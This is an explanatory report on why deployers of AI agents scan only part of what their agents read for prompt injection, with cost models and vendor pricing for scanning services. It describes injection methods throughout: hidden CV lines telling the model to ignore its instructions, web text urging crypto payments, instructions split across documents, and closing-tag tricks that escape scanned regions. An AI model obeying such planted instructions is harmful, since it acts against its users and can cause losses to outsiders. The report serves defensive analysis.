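# How cost pressure leads deployers of AI agents to scan selectively for prompt injection, and who bears the losses

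## Prompt injection, scanning and the deployer's decision

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to open web pages, read and send email, run code or make payments. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers. Prompt injection is text that some of them write to make the model follow their instructions instead of its user's. The deployer, the firm or person that puts the agent to use, can pay for scans, in which a classifier or a second model checks incoming text before the agent uses it. Scans cost money, add delay and sometimes flag harmless text, so deployers often scan only part of what their agents read. When an attack arrives in the unscanned part, the loss may fall on the deployer, its customers, or people who had never heard of the agent. How the loss is divided among them affects how much scanning a deployer will pay for.

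### Why planted text can redirect an agent

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop in which agents work into six steps. The model receives standing instructions from the developer and a request from the user. It may then fetch background documents from a database, and it may reason about a plan. Next it writes a tool call, which names a tool and the parameters to run it with. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text it works from. Then the cycle starts again. An agent paying a pile of invoices might repeat the cycle dozens of times, and most rounds bring in text that somebody else wrote.

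An agent is vulnerable at the point where a tool returns its result, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the body of a stranger's email all end up in one context, with only textual markers between them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the markers do not keep data and instructions apart. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and nothing inside it separates data from instructions. SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, can be properly fixed because programmers can specify in advance which part of a query is data. Language models have no equivalent, and David C thinks they may never have one.

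His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. This is "indirect" injection, because the attacker has no access to the system and leaves text where the system will read it. In "direct" injection, the attacker types to the model. Agents with payment tools attract more ambitious attempts. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

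Few pages on the open web contain prompt injections, and most of the injections are crude. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the Common Crawl archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. That is a lower bound, since they searched for known phrasings and would have missed reworded instructions or ones inside images. Many of the injections were not malicious and came from site owners trying to keep AI crawlers off their content or to expose bots by making them print random numbers. Of the 15,387 instances in the full collection, which adds pages from two other search services, about 1,500 were meant to manipulate somebody's reputation, the use that Khodayari and colleagues class as offensive.

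They also gave 13 models pages containing injections and asked for a summary. Small models reading plain text obeyed the planted instruction in up to 8% of trials, while larger models reading pages with their HTML structure intact did so in about 1% or less. Summarizing is a mild test that doesn't show whether an agent with tools would have acted on the instruction. Google's search of Common Crawl, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, found mostly pranks and experiments, though the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

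### What a scan does

A scan checks a tool result before the model reads it. It returns a verdict or a score, and the surrounding software then drops the text, cuts out the suspicious part, or passes the text on with a warning. Two rates describe a scan's quality: the detection rate, which is the share of real attacks it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless texts it flags.

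Because attacks are so rare, even a very small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real finds. Khodayari and colleagues ruled out machine-learning detectors as too expensive for a billion pages. They searched for 3,963 telltale phrases instead and validated the matches through grouping and manual review. The phrases matched on 20,350 Common Crawl pages, of which 9,676 held real injections. The list wrongly flagged only about nine pages in every million, yet more than half of the pages it flagged were harmless, such as tutorials, code samples and news articles about prompt injection. Google had the same problem and describes "an overwhelming number of false positive detections", many of them in research papers and security articles.

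Attackers can also evade phrase lists by rewording, and David C warns against relying on the lists for that reason. A trained classifier or a second model can catch wording that nobody has listed, but it costs more, and measured detection rates depend heavily on the test. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, simulated a four-layer filter for government chatbots on 1,436 scenarios. It caught 72.9% of the adversarial ones and flagged 13.8% of the harmless ones, though the latter figure fell to 2.9% when the filter could mark doubtful cases instead of blocking them. Detection was 47% on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, compared with 70% on scenarios that Patil had written. Most of these tests involve users misbehaving in conversation rather than text planted in documents, so the results are only a rough guide to how well filters protect agents. Patil also cites Nasr, Carlini and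 colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Scanning is among the cheaper defences. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Text filters were efficient but failed against sophisticated attacks, while some methods that police the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that the threat is not something "you 'solve' and move on". David C advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what the agent can then do, for instance by withholding powerful tools while it reads mail from outsiders. A deployer that does this loses less when an attack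 is missed, so it also gains less from scanning.

### The parties and the three costs

A bookkeeping firm that uses an agent to read clients' email and pay their invoices is an example of a deployer. It rents the language model from a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and it may buy scans from a scanning vendor, which is sometimes the cloud company that hosts the model. The firm's clients are the users. Outsiders are everyone else the agent's actions can affect, such as a supplier whose bank details are in a client's mailbox.

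Scanning burdens the bookkeeping firm in three ways. First, the vendor charges for each scan, often by the length of the text, as Amazon does for its Bedrock Guardrails service. This is the only one of the three burdens that appears on a bill. Second, the agent has to wait for each result, and these short delays add up because it repeats its loop many times. Third, every false alarm means that an invoice isn't paid until an employee looks at it, or that a job fails for no reason the client can see.

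### When a deployer scans

Write *p* for the chance that a given text carries an attack, *d* for the detection rate, and *L* for the total loss, to everybody, from an attack that reaches the agent. On average a scan prevents harm worth *p·d·L*. Let *s* be the fraction of *L* that the deployer itself pays, *c* the price of the scan, *f* the false-alarm rate and *F* the cost of one false alarm. A deployer that looks only to its own accounts scans if

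*p·d·s·L > c + f·F*

and society as a whole gains from the scan if

*p·d·L > c + f·F*.

The two conditions differ only in *s*. When *s* is 1, the deployer pays for all the harm, so its interest coincides with everyone's.

*L* is an average over all the attacks that reach the agent, including those that the model ignores. If one attack in a hundred works and a success costs $100,000, *L* is $1,000. The rule has no separate term for delay, but one can estimate its cost in money and add that to *c*. The rule also assumes that the deployer bears all of *F*, but in practice users bear some of that cost through waiting and failed jobs. To that extent, the deployer has a reason to scan too much, the opposite of the incentives described below.

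Suppose, for illustration, that a tool returns a text of 4,000 characters, which costs $0.00032 to scan. The chance of an attack is one in a million, close to what the Khodayari figures suggest for offensive injections on ordinary web pages. It would be much higher for a mailbox that attackers have targeted. The scan detects 80% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. An attack costs $1,000 and a false alarm costs $0.10. The deployer pays a fifth of any loss, so *s* is 0.2.

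The scan is then worth $0.0008 to society (one millionth × 0.8 × $1,000) and a fifth of that, $0.00016, to the deployer. It costs $0.00032 plus $0.0001 for false alarms, or $0.00042 in all. The deployer therefore skips it, although its value to society is nearly twice its cost. The table gives the same sums for a million such texts, along with a second case in which the false-alarm rate is 1%.

| Per million texts | False-alarm rate 0.1% | False-alarm rate 1% |
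|---|---|---|
| Price of scanning | $320 | $320 |
| Cost of false alarms | $100 | $1,000 |
| Total cost | $420 | $1,320 |
| Harm prevented, to everybody | $800 | $800 |
| Harm prevented, to the deployer | $160 | $160 |

In the second case the scan costs more than all the harm it prevents, and skipping it is the right choice for society too. The line runs at a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. An unscanned text is therefore not, taken alone, a sign of neglect. Patil's filter, even at its better rate of 2.9%, would run up $2,900 in false alarms per million texts if each cost ten cents, more than three times the harm at stake. (That comparison is probably unkind to the filter, since many of the harmless prompts in the test come from a set designed to trip over-cautious systems, and a flag may cost less than a block.)

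With *s* at 0.2, even a scan with no false alarms would cost the deployer $320 and save it only $160. For the deployer to break even, either the price of scanning must fall by half or the deployer's share of the loss must rise. Liability rules and contracts can raise that share.

The same rule also gives the level of risk above which a text is worth scanning. At the lower false-alarm rate, society gains from scanning any text with more than about a 0.5-in-a-million chance of carrying an attack, but the deployer scans only above 2.6 in a million. Both would reasonably scan selectively, giving more attention to email from strangers than to the firm's own price list. But a deployer with a small share of the loss leaves texts between the two thresholds unchecked, even though checking them would benefit society.

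### Why the deployer's share can be small

An externality is a cost that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. If the bookkeeping firm's agent leaks a supplier's bank details, the supplier had no say in whether the firm scanned its mail, and the firm may never hear of the fraud that follows. The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), argued that such externalities may lead private firms to underinvest in cybersecurity. It called the underinvestment rational, so a firm need not be careless or badly informed to spend too little on security.

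Moral hazard is a related problem, in which someone takes less care because another party bears the loss, usually under an agreement. A firm gains less from each scan if its insurance pays for agent mishaps or its terms of service leave such losses with its clients. Insurers that can observe a customer's precautions can charge more when precautions are missing. It is less clear whether anyone can observe how much of what an agent reads gets scanned.

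Ordinary buyers face the same difficulty. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a market for used cars in which sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not. Buyers will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars find the price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average further. A client choosing between two bookkeeping firms cannot see which of them scans its email. The careful firm has higher costs and can't easily prove that it scans, so it is at a disadvantage when firms compete on price. Deployers have the same problem when they buy scans. The gap between published and adaptive results in the Nasr and Carlini work suggests that deployers can learn little from an advertised detection rate, and David C advises them to be suspicious of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

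Economists who study accident law generally want losses to fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. There is a decent argument that for prompt injection this is the deployer, which alone knows what its agent reads and which tools it has, and can remove a tool at no cost. But a model provider can train its model to resist planted instructions once for all its customers, and a scanning vendor sees attacks across many deployers. Users and outsiders are the least plausible candidates, since they usually see neither the text the agent reads nor its settings. The answer may well differ between a bank with a security team and a shop that rents a ready-made agent.

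### How much a firm should spend in total

The rule above takes one text at a time. For a firm's whole security budget the standard model is that of Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider something worth protecting, such as a customer list, and describe it with three numbers: the loss *λ* if a breach occurs, the probability *t* that somebody attacks, and the vulnerability *v*, which is the probability that an attack succeeds. With no new spending the expected loss is *v·t·λ*. Spending an amount *z* lowers the probability of success from *v* to *S(z, v)*, and the firm chooses *z* to maximize

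*[v − S(z, v)]·t·λ − z*.

It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

How far that goes depends on the shape of *S*. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. They study two families of functions, *v/(αz + 1)^β* and *v^(αz + 1)*, where *α* and *β* measure how productive the spending is. For both, they prove that the best level of spending is always below 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss. Often it is much lower; in the first family with *β* = 1, it never exceeds 25%. In the second family, information that is almost certain to leak may not be worth protecting at all, because a modest sum barely changes the odds.

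The proof makes strong simplifying assumptions. The firm is risk-neutral, so it cares only about average outcomes, and the loss is not catastrophic. The model covers a single period and one threat, whose probability the firm cannot change, and new spending has no fixed cost. The result has nevertheless become a rule of thumb. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb taught, summarized it as showing that spending above 37% is generally uneconomical.

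The ceiling does not hold in general. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed functions that satisfy all the original assumptions but make it optimal to spend up to 50% of the expected loss. After relaxing one technical condition, he got arbitrarily close to 100%. The scanning example also exceeds the ceiling. The expected loss is $1,000 per million texts, and a scan that costs $420 including false alarms, or 42% of that loss, is worth buying from society's point of view. This happens because a scan removes four-fifths of the risk in one step, whereas Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can buy protection in small increments.

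The fixed probability of attack is a more serious weakness, because attackers prefer targets with higher returns. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and benefits, and finds that the Gordon-Loeb figure is too low for a prudent defence over broad ranges of vulnerability. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) let each attack raise the chance of another soon after, as happens when word of a weakness spreads. They find that a budget that responds to attacks does better than a constant one. By the same logic, a deployer that set its scanning policy using *p* from a quiet month would be underprotected when a working injection starts to circulate.

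Gordon and Loeb, however, define *λ* as the monetary loss to the firm, so harm to clients or outsiders counts only if it comes back to the firm as a lawsuit, a refund or lost business. A deployer that bore a fifth of the loss and followed the 37% rule would therefore spend at most about 7% of the total expected harm. In the example, that is $74 per million texts, while the scanning vendor charges $320.

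## Amazon Bedrock Guardrails: paying by the character

The $320 comes from *Amazon Bedrock*, a price list published by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Bedrock rents out language models from several companies, and Bedrock Guardrails is an optional extra that checks the text going into and out of them. AWS bills for these checks in text units of up to 1,000 characters and rounds up, so a text of 5,600 characters counts as six units. Because of the rounding, a tool result that reads only "Payment accepted" costs as much to scan as a paragraph of 1,000 characters.

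In August 2026 the prompt-attack check cost $0.08 per 1,000 text units when a deployer bought it alone. AWS introduced that option in June with the InvokeGuardrailChecks API, described in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). The older APIs bundle the check with content filters for hate speech, violence and similar material, at $0.15 per 1,000 text units. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% cut in the price of content filters, which implies an earlier price of $0.75.

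AWS charges for a scan whether or not it finds anything. A guardrail attached to a model call normally checks both the prompt and the model's reply, and the deployer pays for both checks, as AWS explains in *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. When a scan blocks a prompt, the deployer saves the price of the model call, but that saving is negligible if only one text in a million is an attack.

Google and Microsoft sell similar scans. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* costs $0.10 per million tokens after a free allowance of two million a month. Microsoft bills for Prompt Shields, on its Azure cloud, in "text records" that match Amazon's text units, with the first 5,000 a month free, according to its *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane*. Above that allowance, a third-party guide to Azure costs from Turbo360 lists a rate of $0.38 per 1,000 records, about half the $0.75 that Zarfati announced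 in *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (2023). The table converts all of these prices at four characters per token, a rough average for English.

| Scan | Per 1,000 text units | Per million tokens | Per million texts of 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | $0.025 | $0.10 | $100 |
| AWS, prompt-attack check alone | $0.08 | $0.32 | $320 |
| AWS, bundled with content filters | $0.15 | $0.60 | $600 |
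| Azure Prompt Shields | $0.38 | $1.52 | $1,520 |

The most expensive scan costs 15 times as much as the cheapest, enough to change whether scanning is worthwhile in the earlier example. In that example, scanning a million texts prevented $800 of harm, of which $160 would have fallen on the deployer, and false alarms cost $100. Suppose that all four scans perform equally well, though we can't tell from the vendors' prices whether they do. At the Azure price, scanning costs society more than it saves. At either AWS price, scanning benefits society overall but loses the deployer money. Even at Google's price, the deployer's costs of $200 slightly exceed its savings of $160.

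With a prepaid allowance, the deployer in the example would choose to scan. Google Cloud includes three billion tokens of scanning a month in some subscriptions to Security Command Center, its security-monitoring service. Until a subscriber uses these up, it pays nothing for another scan and risks only a false alarm. The deployer's costs would then be $100, less than the $160 that scanning saves.

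### Input tags

A deployer can also cut its bill by scanning fewer characters. It does this with input tags, which mark the parts of a prompt that Guardrails should check. In *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, AWS says that tagging improves performance and reduces costs, and it suggests text to leave untagged. A system that looks up documents before answering might skip the developer's instructions and any search results from trusted sources, and a chatbot might skip the conversation history, which "may have already been evaluated".

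A prompt might contain 3,000 characters of developer instructions, 16,000 characters of search results and a 1,000-character question. Tagging only the question reduces the text checked from 20 text units to one. At the bundled rate, checking a million such prompts would cost $150 instead of $3,000.

If a prompt has tags, Guardrails processes only the text inside them. Without tags, most filters process the whole prompt, but the prompt-attack filter does nothing on InvokeModel, Bedrock's basic interface for calling a model. AWS explains in *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that a developer's instruction to act as a banking assistant looks much like an attacker's instruction to act as a chemistry expert, and the tags separate the two. A deployer that switches on the filter but forgets the tags could therefore pay for the other content filters to process every character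 and still have no check for injection.

An attacker who guessed a tag's name could also write a closing tag into their own text and put malicious instructions after it, outside the scanned area. AWS recommends giving the tag a new random suffix for each request.

This advice fits a chatbot better than an agent. AWS defines prompt injection as something in a user's prompt and tells deployers to tag user input. That covers direct injection, but the greater danger to an agent is indirect injection, which arrives in tool results. AWS states in *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* that a guardrail attached to a call on Converse, Bedrock's interface for conversations, does not evaluate tool results. The bookkeeping firm could attach a guardrail and pay to scan every client's message and every reply without ever scanning an invoice.

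To close that gap, the firm has to add its own scan. It can call InvokeGuardrailChecks each time a tool returns something, a use AWS lists in *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. The check returns a score between 0 and 1 but doesn't block anything. The firm decides which scores count as attacks and what happens next, so it also chooses how many false alarms to accept to catch more attacks.

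AWS describes another method in *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*. The deployer adds code that runs automatically before and after each tool call and sends the text to a guardrail. But the sample code labels tool results as output, and the prompt-attack filter settings in AWS's API documentation cover only input. A deployer that copied the code unchanged might be checking web pages for hate speech and personal data but not for injection.

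Other software has different defaults. Agentgateway, a program that passes requests between agents and models, includes tool results in the text it sends for checking unless the deployer narrows the scope, according to its *Bedrock Guardrails* documentation. Two firms that use Bedrock Guardrails can therefore be scanning quite different things, even if neither chose what to scan.

### When a source deserves trust

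A deployer can reasonably leave a source unscanned if it would let anyone who can write to that source give the agent instructions. A price list that two employees maintain meets that standard, and so does a product manual if someone reviews the changes. The chance of an attack in such a text is close to zero, so skipping the scan is the right decision for society as well as for the deployer.

Owning a database is a poor guide to whether its contents are safe. The recruiter in David C's example keeps CVs on its own system, but strangers wrote all of them. The same goes for support tickets, product reviews, notes copied from a web form, and a shared drive that automatically saves email attachments. An agent's own notes can also be unsafe, because its summary of a web page may repeat an instruction planted there.

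AWS's advice on this point is inconsistent. In the Strands post, AWS recommends strict filtering for web search results but treats customer records as internal data that mainly need a check for personal information. Those records often include text the customer typed, such as a delivery note or a complaint. In an overview, *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS suggests that some applications may need to check only user input and can leave out search results, but here it doesn't describe those results as "trusted".

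Leaving out the conversation history makes sense only if each part was scanned when it was new. Agents on Converse don't meet that condition, because their history consists largely of tool results that the guardrail never evaluated. A deployer who follows both pieces of advice, each sensible for a chatbot, could end up with invoices that are never scanned.

In *Prompt injection security*, AWS makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection. It compares the problem to SQL injection, where the cloud company supplies a secure database and the customer writes safe queries. David C rejects that comparison, but the customer is still best placed to find out who can write to its sources. Finding out takes staff time, and a customer that pays a fifth of any loss has only a fifth of the incentive it would have if it paid the full amount.

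The deployer can at least measure how much it scans. On Converse, an optional record shows how many of the total characters the guardrail checked, 39 of 72 in AWS's example. InvokeGuardrailChecks reports how many text units each check processed, according to AWS's *Using the API*. An insurer or a client could ask for these figures to partly observe how careful the deployer is, but the figures would not show whether the unscanned text came from the firm itself, such as its price list, or from a stranger, such as an email.

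### The bill for a 20-step job

Agents raise the cost of scanning because they keep rereading. Suppose that a job takes 20 steps and that each step adds 5,000 tokens, or 20 text units, to the context. By the end the context holds 100,000 tokens. The model works through the whole of it at every step, so over the job it reads

5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050,000 tokens.

Suppose an agent's job has 20 steps, each adding 20 text units to the prompt. At $0.08 per 1,000 units, a deployer that scans the entire prompt at every step pays $0.336 for 4,200 units. A deployer that scans each new piece once, on arrival, pays $0.032 for 400 units. For a job of *n* steps of equal size, rescanning costs (*n* + 1)/2 times as much as scanning once. With 40 steps, rescanning would cost $1.31 and scanning once would cost $0.064.

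At Google's rate, the same job costs $0.105 with rescanning and $0.01 without. At Azure's rate, it costs $1.60 with rescanning and $0.15 without. The agentgateway default covers the system prompt, messages and tool results, so it would result in the higher bill if the program submits the full history with every model call.

The model's own bill grows more slowly because the provider caches its processing of earlier text and charges much less to reuse it. In August 2026, AWS charged $2.75 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to process and store new text, and $0.22 per million to read it back. In the 20-step job, the agent stores 100,000 tokens for $0.275 and reads back 950,000 for $0.209, a total of $0.484. GPT-5.6 Luna costs a tenth as much, and GPT-5.6 Sol two and a half times as much. The table's last two columns give the price of scanning as a share of the model's input bill.

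| Model | Model's input bill | Rescanning everything ($0.336) | Scanning each piece once ($0.032) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.21 | 28% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $0.484 | 69% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.048 | 694% | 66% |

(The deployer also pays for what the model writes. At 500 tokens a step, that would add $0.13 on Terra and $0.013 on Luna.)

AWS lists no discount for text it has already scanned, so rescanning a million tokens costs $0.32, compared with $0.22 to process them again with Terra and $0.022 with Luna.

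The scanning price is the same whatever the model, so scanning adds proportionally more to the bill as models get cheaper. Scanning each piece once adds a negligible amount to the input bill on Sol, but two-thirds on Luna. Deployers will probably move more work to cheap models, and AWS is making that easier. A routing feature it announced on December 1 picks a model to suit each request and can cut the cost of running models by up to half, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026). If the saving reaches half, the cost of scanning relative to the model's bill doubles.

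The model's price should not affect the decision, because it does not appear in the rule for when to scan. But firms budget for a whole job and often compete on its price, and a manager looking for savings will notice a charge that adds 66% sooner than one that adds 3%. Scanning may also matter most for cheap models. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, small models were the most likely to obey planted instructions. If cheap commercial models behave similarly, the pressure to drop scanning is greatest where an attack is most likely to work.

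### What scanning once can miss

Rescanning everything is hard to justify given the earlier numbers. In a 20-step job, the average text is scanned 10.5 times, which costs $0.00336 in total if it is 4,000 characters long. That is more than four times the $0.0008 that the first scan was worth to society, and the later scans mostly repeat the first.

Scanning documents together can help when an attacker splits an instruction between them. One document might list a bank account under "reference details", and another, three steps later, might contain a request to pay the account in the reference details. Each looks like ordinary business text, so a scan that checks them one at a time is unlikely to flag either.

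Scanning the full prompt would let the scanner check both halves of the attack together, unless software cuts the text into chunks first. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* documents a gateway that sends Azure at most 10,000 characters per call and checks the chunks one at a time. At that limit, the example's finished context of 400,000 characters would become 40 chunks. The deployer would pay to scan the whole context, wait for 40 checks, and still miss the attack if its halves fell into different chunks.

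A cheaper compromise is to scan each new piece together with the one before it, which costs about $0.062 for the job but catches only attacks in neighbouring pieces. Another is to scan each piece once on arrival, then scan the whole context just before the agent makes a payment. With a single payment at the end, that costs $0.064, less than a fifth of the cost of rescanning at every step. For an agent that reads a lot and pays rarely, the second option looks like the better choice, provided the scanner can process the whole context at once.

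On November 29, 2026, AWS announced a check that takes account of earlier steps. According to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), the deployer supplies its instructions and the earlier turns, and the service selects the parts relevant to the new text. AWS intends the check to catch attacks that are spread over several turns or hidden in tool results, and hopes it will raise fewer false alarms on harmless instructions, such as telling a coding agent to ignore generated files. The announcement gave no detection or false-alarm rates. The preview is open only to customers AWS approves, in two US regions. At the current rate, checking the 20-step job would cost about $0.03 if AWS charged only for the new text, and about $0.34 if it also charged for all the history the deployer sends.

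## Google Model Armor: delay, false alarms and skipped scans

Google's Model Armor was the cheapest of the four scans in the price comparison. In Gemini Enterprise, an AI assistant for workplaces, it comes at no extra charge, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*. But it slows agents down and sometimes blocks harmless text, and an agent that depends on it may have to stop when the service fails. Deployers can avoid much of this by changing settings, mostly to scan less text or act on fewer of the results.

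### When a scan cannot run

Model Armor runs separately from the model it protects, so it can fail while the model keeps working. A fail-open system then sends the text to the model unchecked, and a fail-closed system stops the request.

Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google's service for building and running agents, sometimes skips the Model Armor check and continues. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, this happens when Model Armor isn't available in the region, when the platform can't reach it, or when an error occurs inside it. Google warns that this "can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses". An outage may last only minutes, but a deployer in a region without Model Armor would have no scanning until it switched regions or Google extended the service there. The platform reports permission and quota errors if the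 deployer has set Model Armor to block.

In Gemini Enterprise, the administrator chooses whether to allow or block interactions when Model Armor fails. If the setting is left blank in the API, the assistant fails closed, meaning it blocks them. In the web console, administrators who want it to fail closed have to switch off a toggle that allows interactions during a failure, which suggests that the toggle is on by default. A third Google product, Agent Gateway, controls traffic between agents and the systems they use. The sample configuration in Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* fails closed if Model Armor doesn't respond within one second.

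Failing closed stops the deployer's agents and draws complaints from its clients, while failing open probably goes unnoticed and may leave outsiders with much of any loss. The service-level agreement for Gemini Enterprise, in which Google promises a certain level of availability, adds to this imbalance because it doesn't count blocked queries as violations in either mode. So a deployer that fails closed apparently can't hold Google to the agreement for the work it loses.

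Failing open can still be the right choice. In the running example, a scan prevents $0.0008 of expected harm per text. If holding up a text during an outage costs $0.10, the same as a false alarm, then failing closed costs society 125 times as much as it saves. Failing closed becomes worthwhile for society when more than one text in 8,000 carries an attack, and for a deployer that pays a fifth of the loss when more than one in 1,600 does. (Both thresholds would be lower if the outage is short and the agent can try again.) A price list falls far below both thresholds, but a mailbox that attackers have targeted might fall between them. A larger potential loss also favors failing closed. For agents that do authorized cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends failing closed if the review of a sensitive action times out.

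### Thresholds and false alarms

Model Armor rates its confidence that a text contains an injection as low, medium or high, and the deployer decides which ratings count as a detection. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends the "High" threshold for "Production environments that prioritize uninterrupted user interactions". At that setting, the filter flags only near-certain violations and has a very low risk of false alarms. "Medium and above" is for standard business applications. Google urges caution with "Low and above" because it raises many false alarms, but considers it potentially suitable for detecting prompt injection, where missing an attack can be worse than blocking harmless text.

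For a first deployment, Google suggests setting the injection filter to Medium, or to High in applications like Gemini Enterprise, "to avoid false positives". It advises deployers that still get too many false alarms to move up to High. But a sample template in the agent-platform instructions sets the filter to Low. The overview describes the three levels with words such as "moderate" and gives no rates, so deployers have to measure false alarms on their own traffic, as Google advises.

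A deployer that bears only a small share of the losses has a reason to set the threshold too high. Suppose that moving from Medium to High lowers the detection rate from 80% to 60% and halves the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. Per million texts, the deployer saves $50 on false alarms and bears $40 more in losses from attacks, for a net gain of $10. Everyone else loses $160 more. The deployer would still be scanning every text, so a client who asked only how much it scanned would not learn that detection had weakened.

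Deployers also choose what happens after a detection. In "Inspect and block" mode, Model Armor blocks flagged text, while in "Inspect only" mode it logs the detection and lets the text through. Google recommends starting with "Inspect only" to see how much the filter would block, then switching. On the agent platform, the command that turns on project-wide scanning selects "Inspect only" by default. A deployer that runs the command and never changes the setting pays for scans that don't block anything. If it hasn't enabled Google's logging service, it also gets no useful record of what the scans found.

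Google has spent much of 2026 trying to reduce false alarms. It released a new injection-detection model in May and made further corrections in September, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history*. Later that month, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, it added exclusion rules, which let a deployer specify words or patterns that keep setting off the filter by mistake. A better model can reduce false alarms without missing more attacks, but an exclusion rule makes the filter more lenient wherever those words or patterns appear.

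### What Model Armor leaves out

On the agent platform, Model Armor doesn't check prompts that contain documents or images. If the bookkeeping firm's agent received invoices as PDF attachments, the firm itself would have to send each one to Model Armor's API. According to Google Cloud's *Overview* of the integrations, only the Gemini Enterprise integration handles documents, and it doesn't examine images inside them. The agent-platform integration also works only with Gemini models that return their replies whole instead of streaming them word by word.

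Model Armor inspects each prompt and response separately and keeps no conversation history. Amazon's session-aware preview is meant to overcome the same limitation.

The injection filter also has a length limit, currently 65,536 tokens (about 262,000 characters), according to Google Cloud's list of quotas. If the filter finds nothing in a longer text, Model Armor returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of a clean result. The deployer's software has to handle that response separately, because code that looks only for detections would treat the text as safe.

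The limit was 2,000 tokens in mid-2025, and Google Cloud warned at the time that longer texts reduced accuracy without producing an error. Google raised it to 10,000 that July and to the present figure in August 2026. In the earlier 20-step job, each new piece was 5,000 tokens, so even one would have exceeded the 2,000-token limit. Each piece now fits, but the full context exceeds the limit at step 14. A deployer that rescanned the full context at each step would get a skipped result from then on, unless the filter found an attack. The full context would also be too long for a single scan before a payment, though Google lifts the limit for text that a deployer streams to Model Armor in real time.

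Google doesn't charge for data that Model Armor skips. This is fair to customers, but it means that gaps in coverage lower the bill, so a manager who watches only the bill would take them for an improvement.

Busy deployers can also reach Model Armor's quota of 1,200 calls a minute per project. Google's planning example assumes 500 users a minute and two calls per interaction, one for the prompt and one for the response, for a total of 1,000 calls. If each of those users started a 20-step agent job with two calls per step, the total would be 20,000, almost 17 times the quota. The deployer can request a higher quota, but scanning fewer steps is quicker.

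### How gateways choose what to scan

Many deployers reach Model Armor through a gateway such as agentgateway, which selects the text to send. Kong also sells a gateway. According to Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, its plugin sends only the last chat message by default, usually the user's. Kong recommends keeping this setting because combining several messages makes detection less accurate.

Like Amazon's advice on input tags, this suits a chatbot better than an agent. An agent may call the model 20 times after a single request, while the last user message stays the same. If the plugin scans only that message, it checks the same request 20 times and never checks the emails or web pages that arrive in between. Operators can change which text the plugin scans, but in August 2026 Kong fixed a bug that had kept its scanning plugins from following that setting correctly. Some operators may therefore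 have chosen wider coverage without getting it.

The agentgateway program, which is separate from Google's Agent Gateway, sends tool results to Model Armor by default, as it does to Amazon's scanner. But agentgateway's *Google Model Armor* includes a sample configuration that excludes tool results from scanning. An operator who copied it would not scan the text most likely to carry an indirect injection, and might notice only a smaller bill and fewer false alarms.

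Google's Agent Gateway scans what agents send to outside systems and what comes back, if the connection uses a supported format. Between clients and agents, however, it scans messages only if the agent was built with Google's own development kit, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway*. Messages to and from agents built with other tools, such as LangChain, never reach Model Armor.

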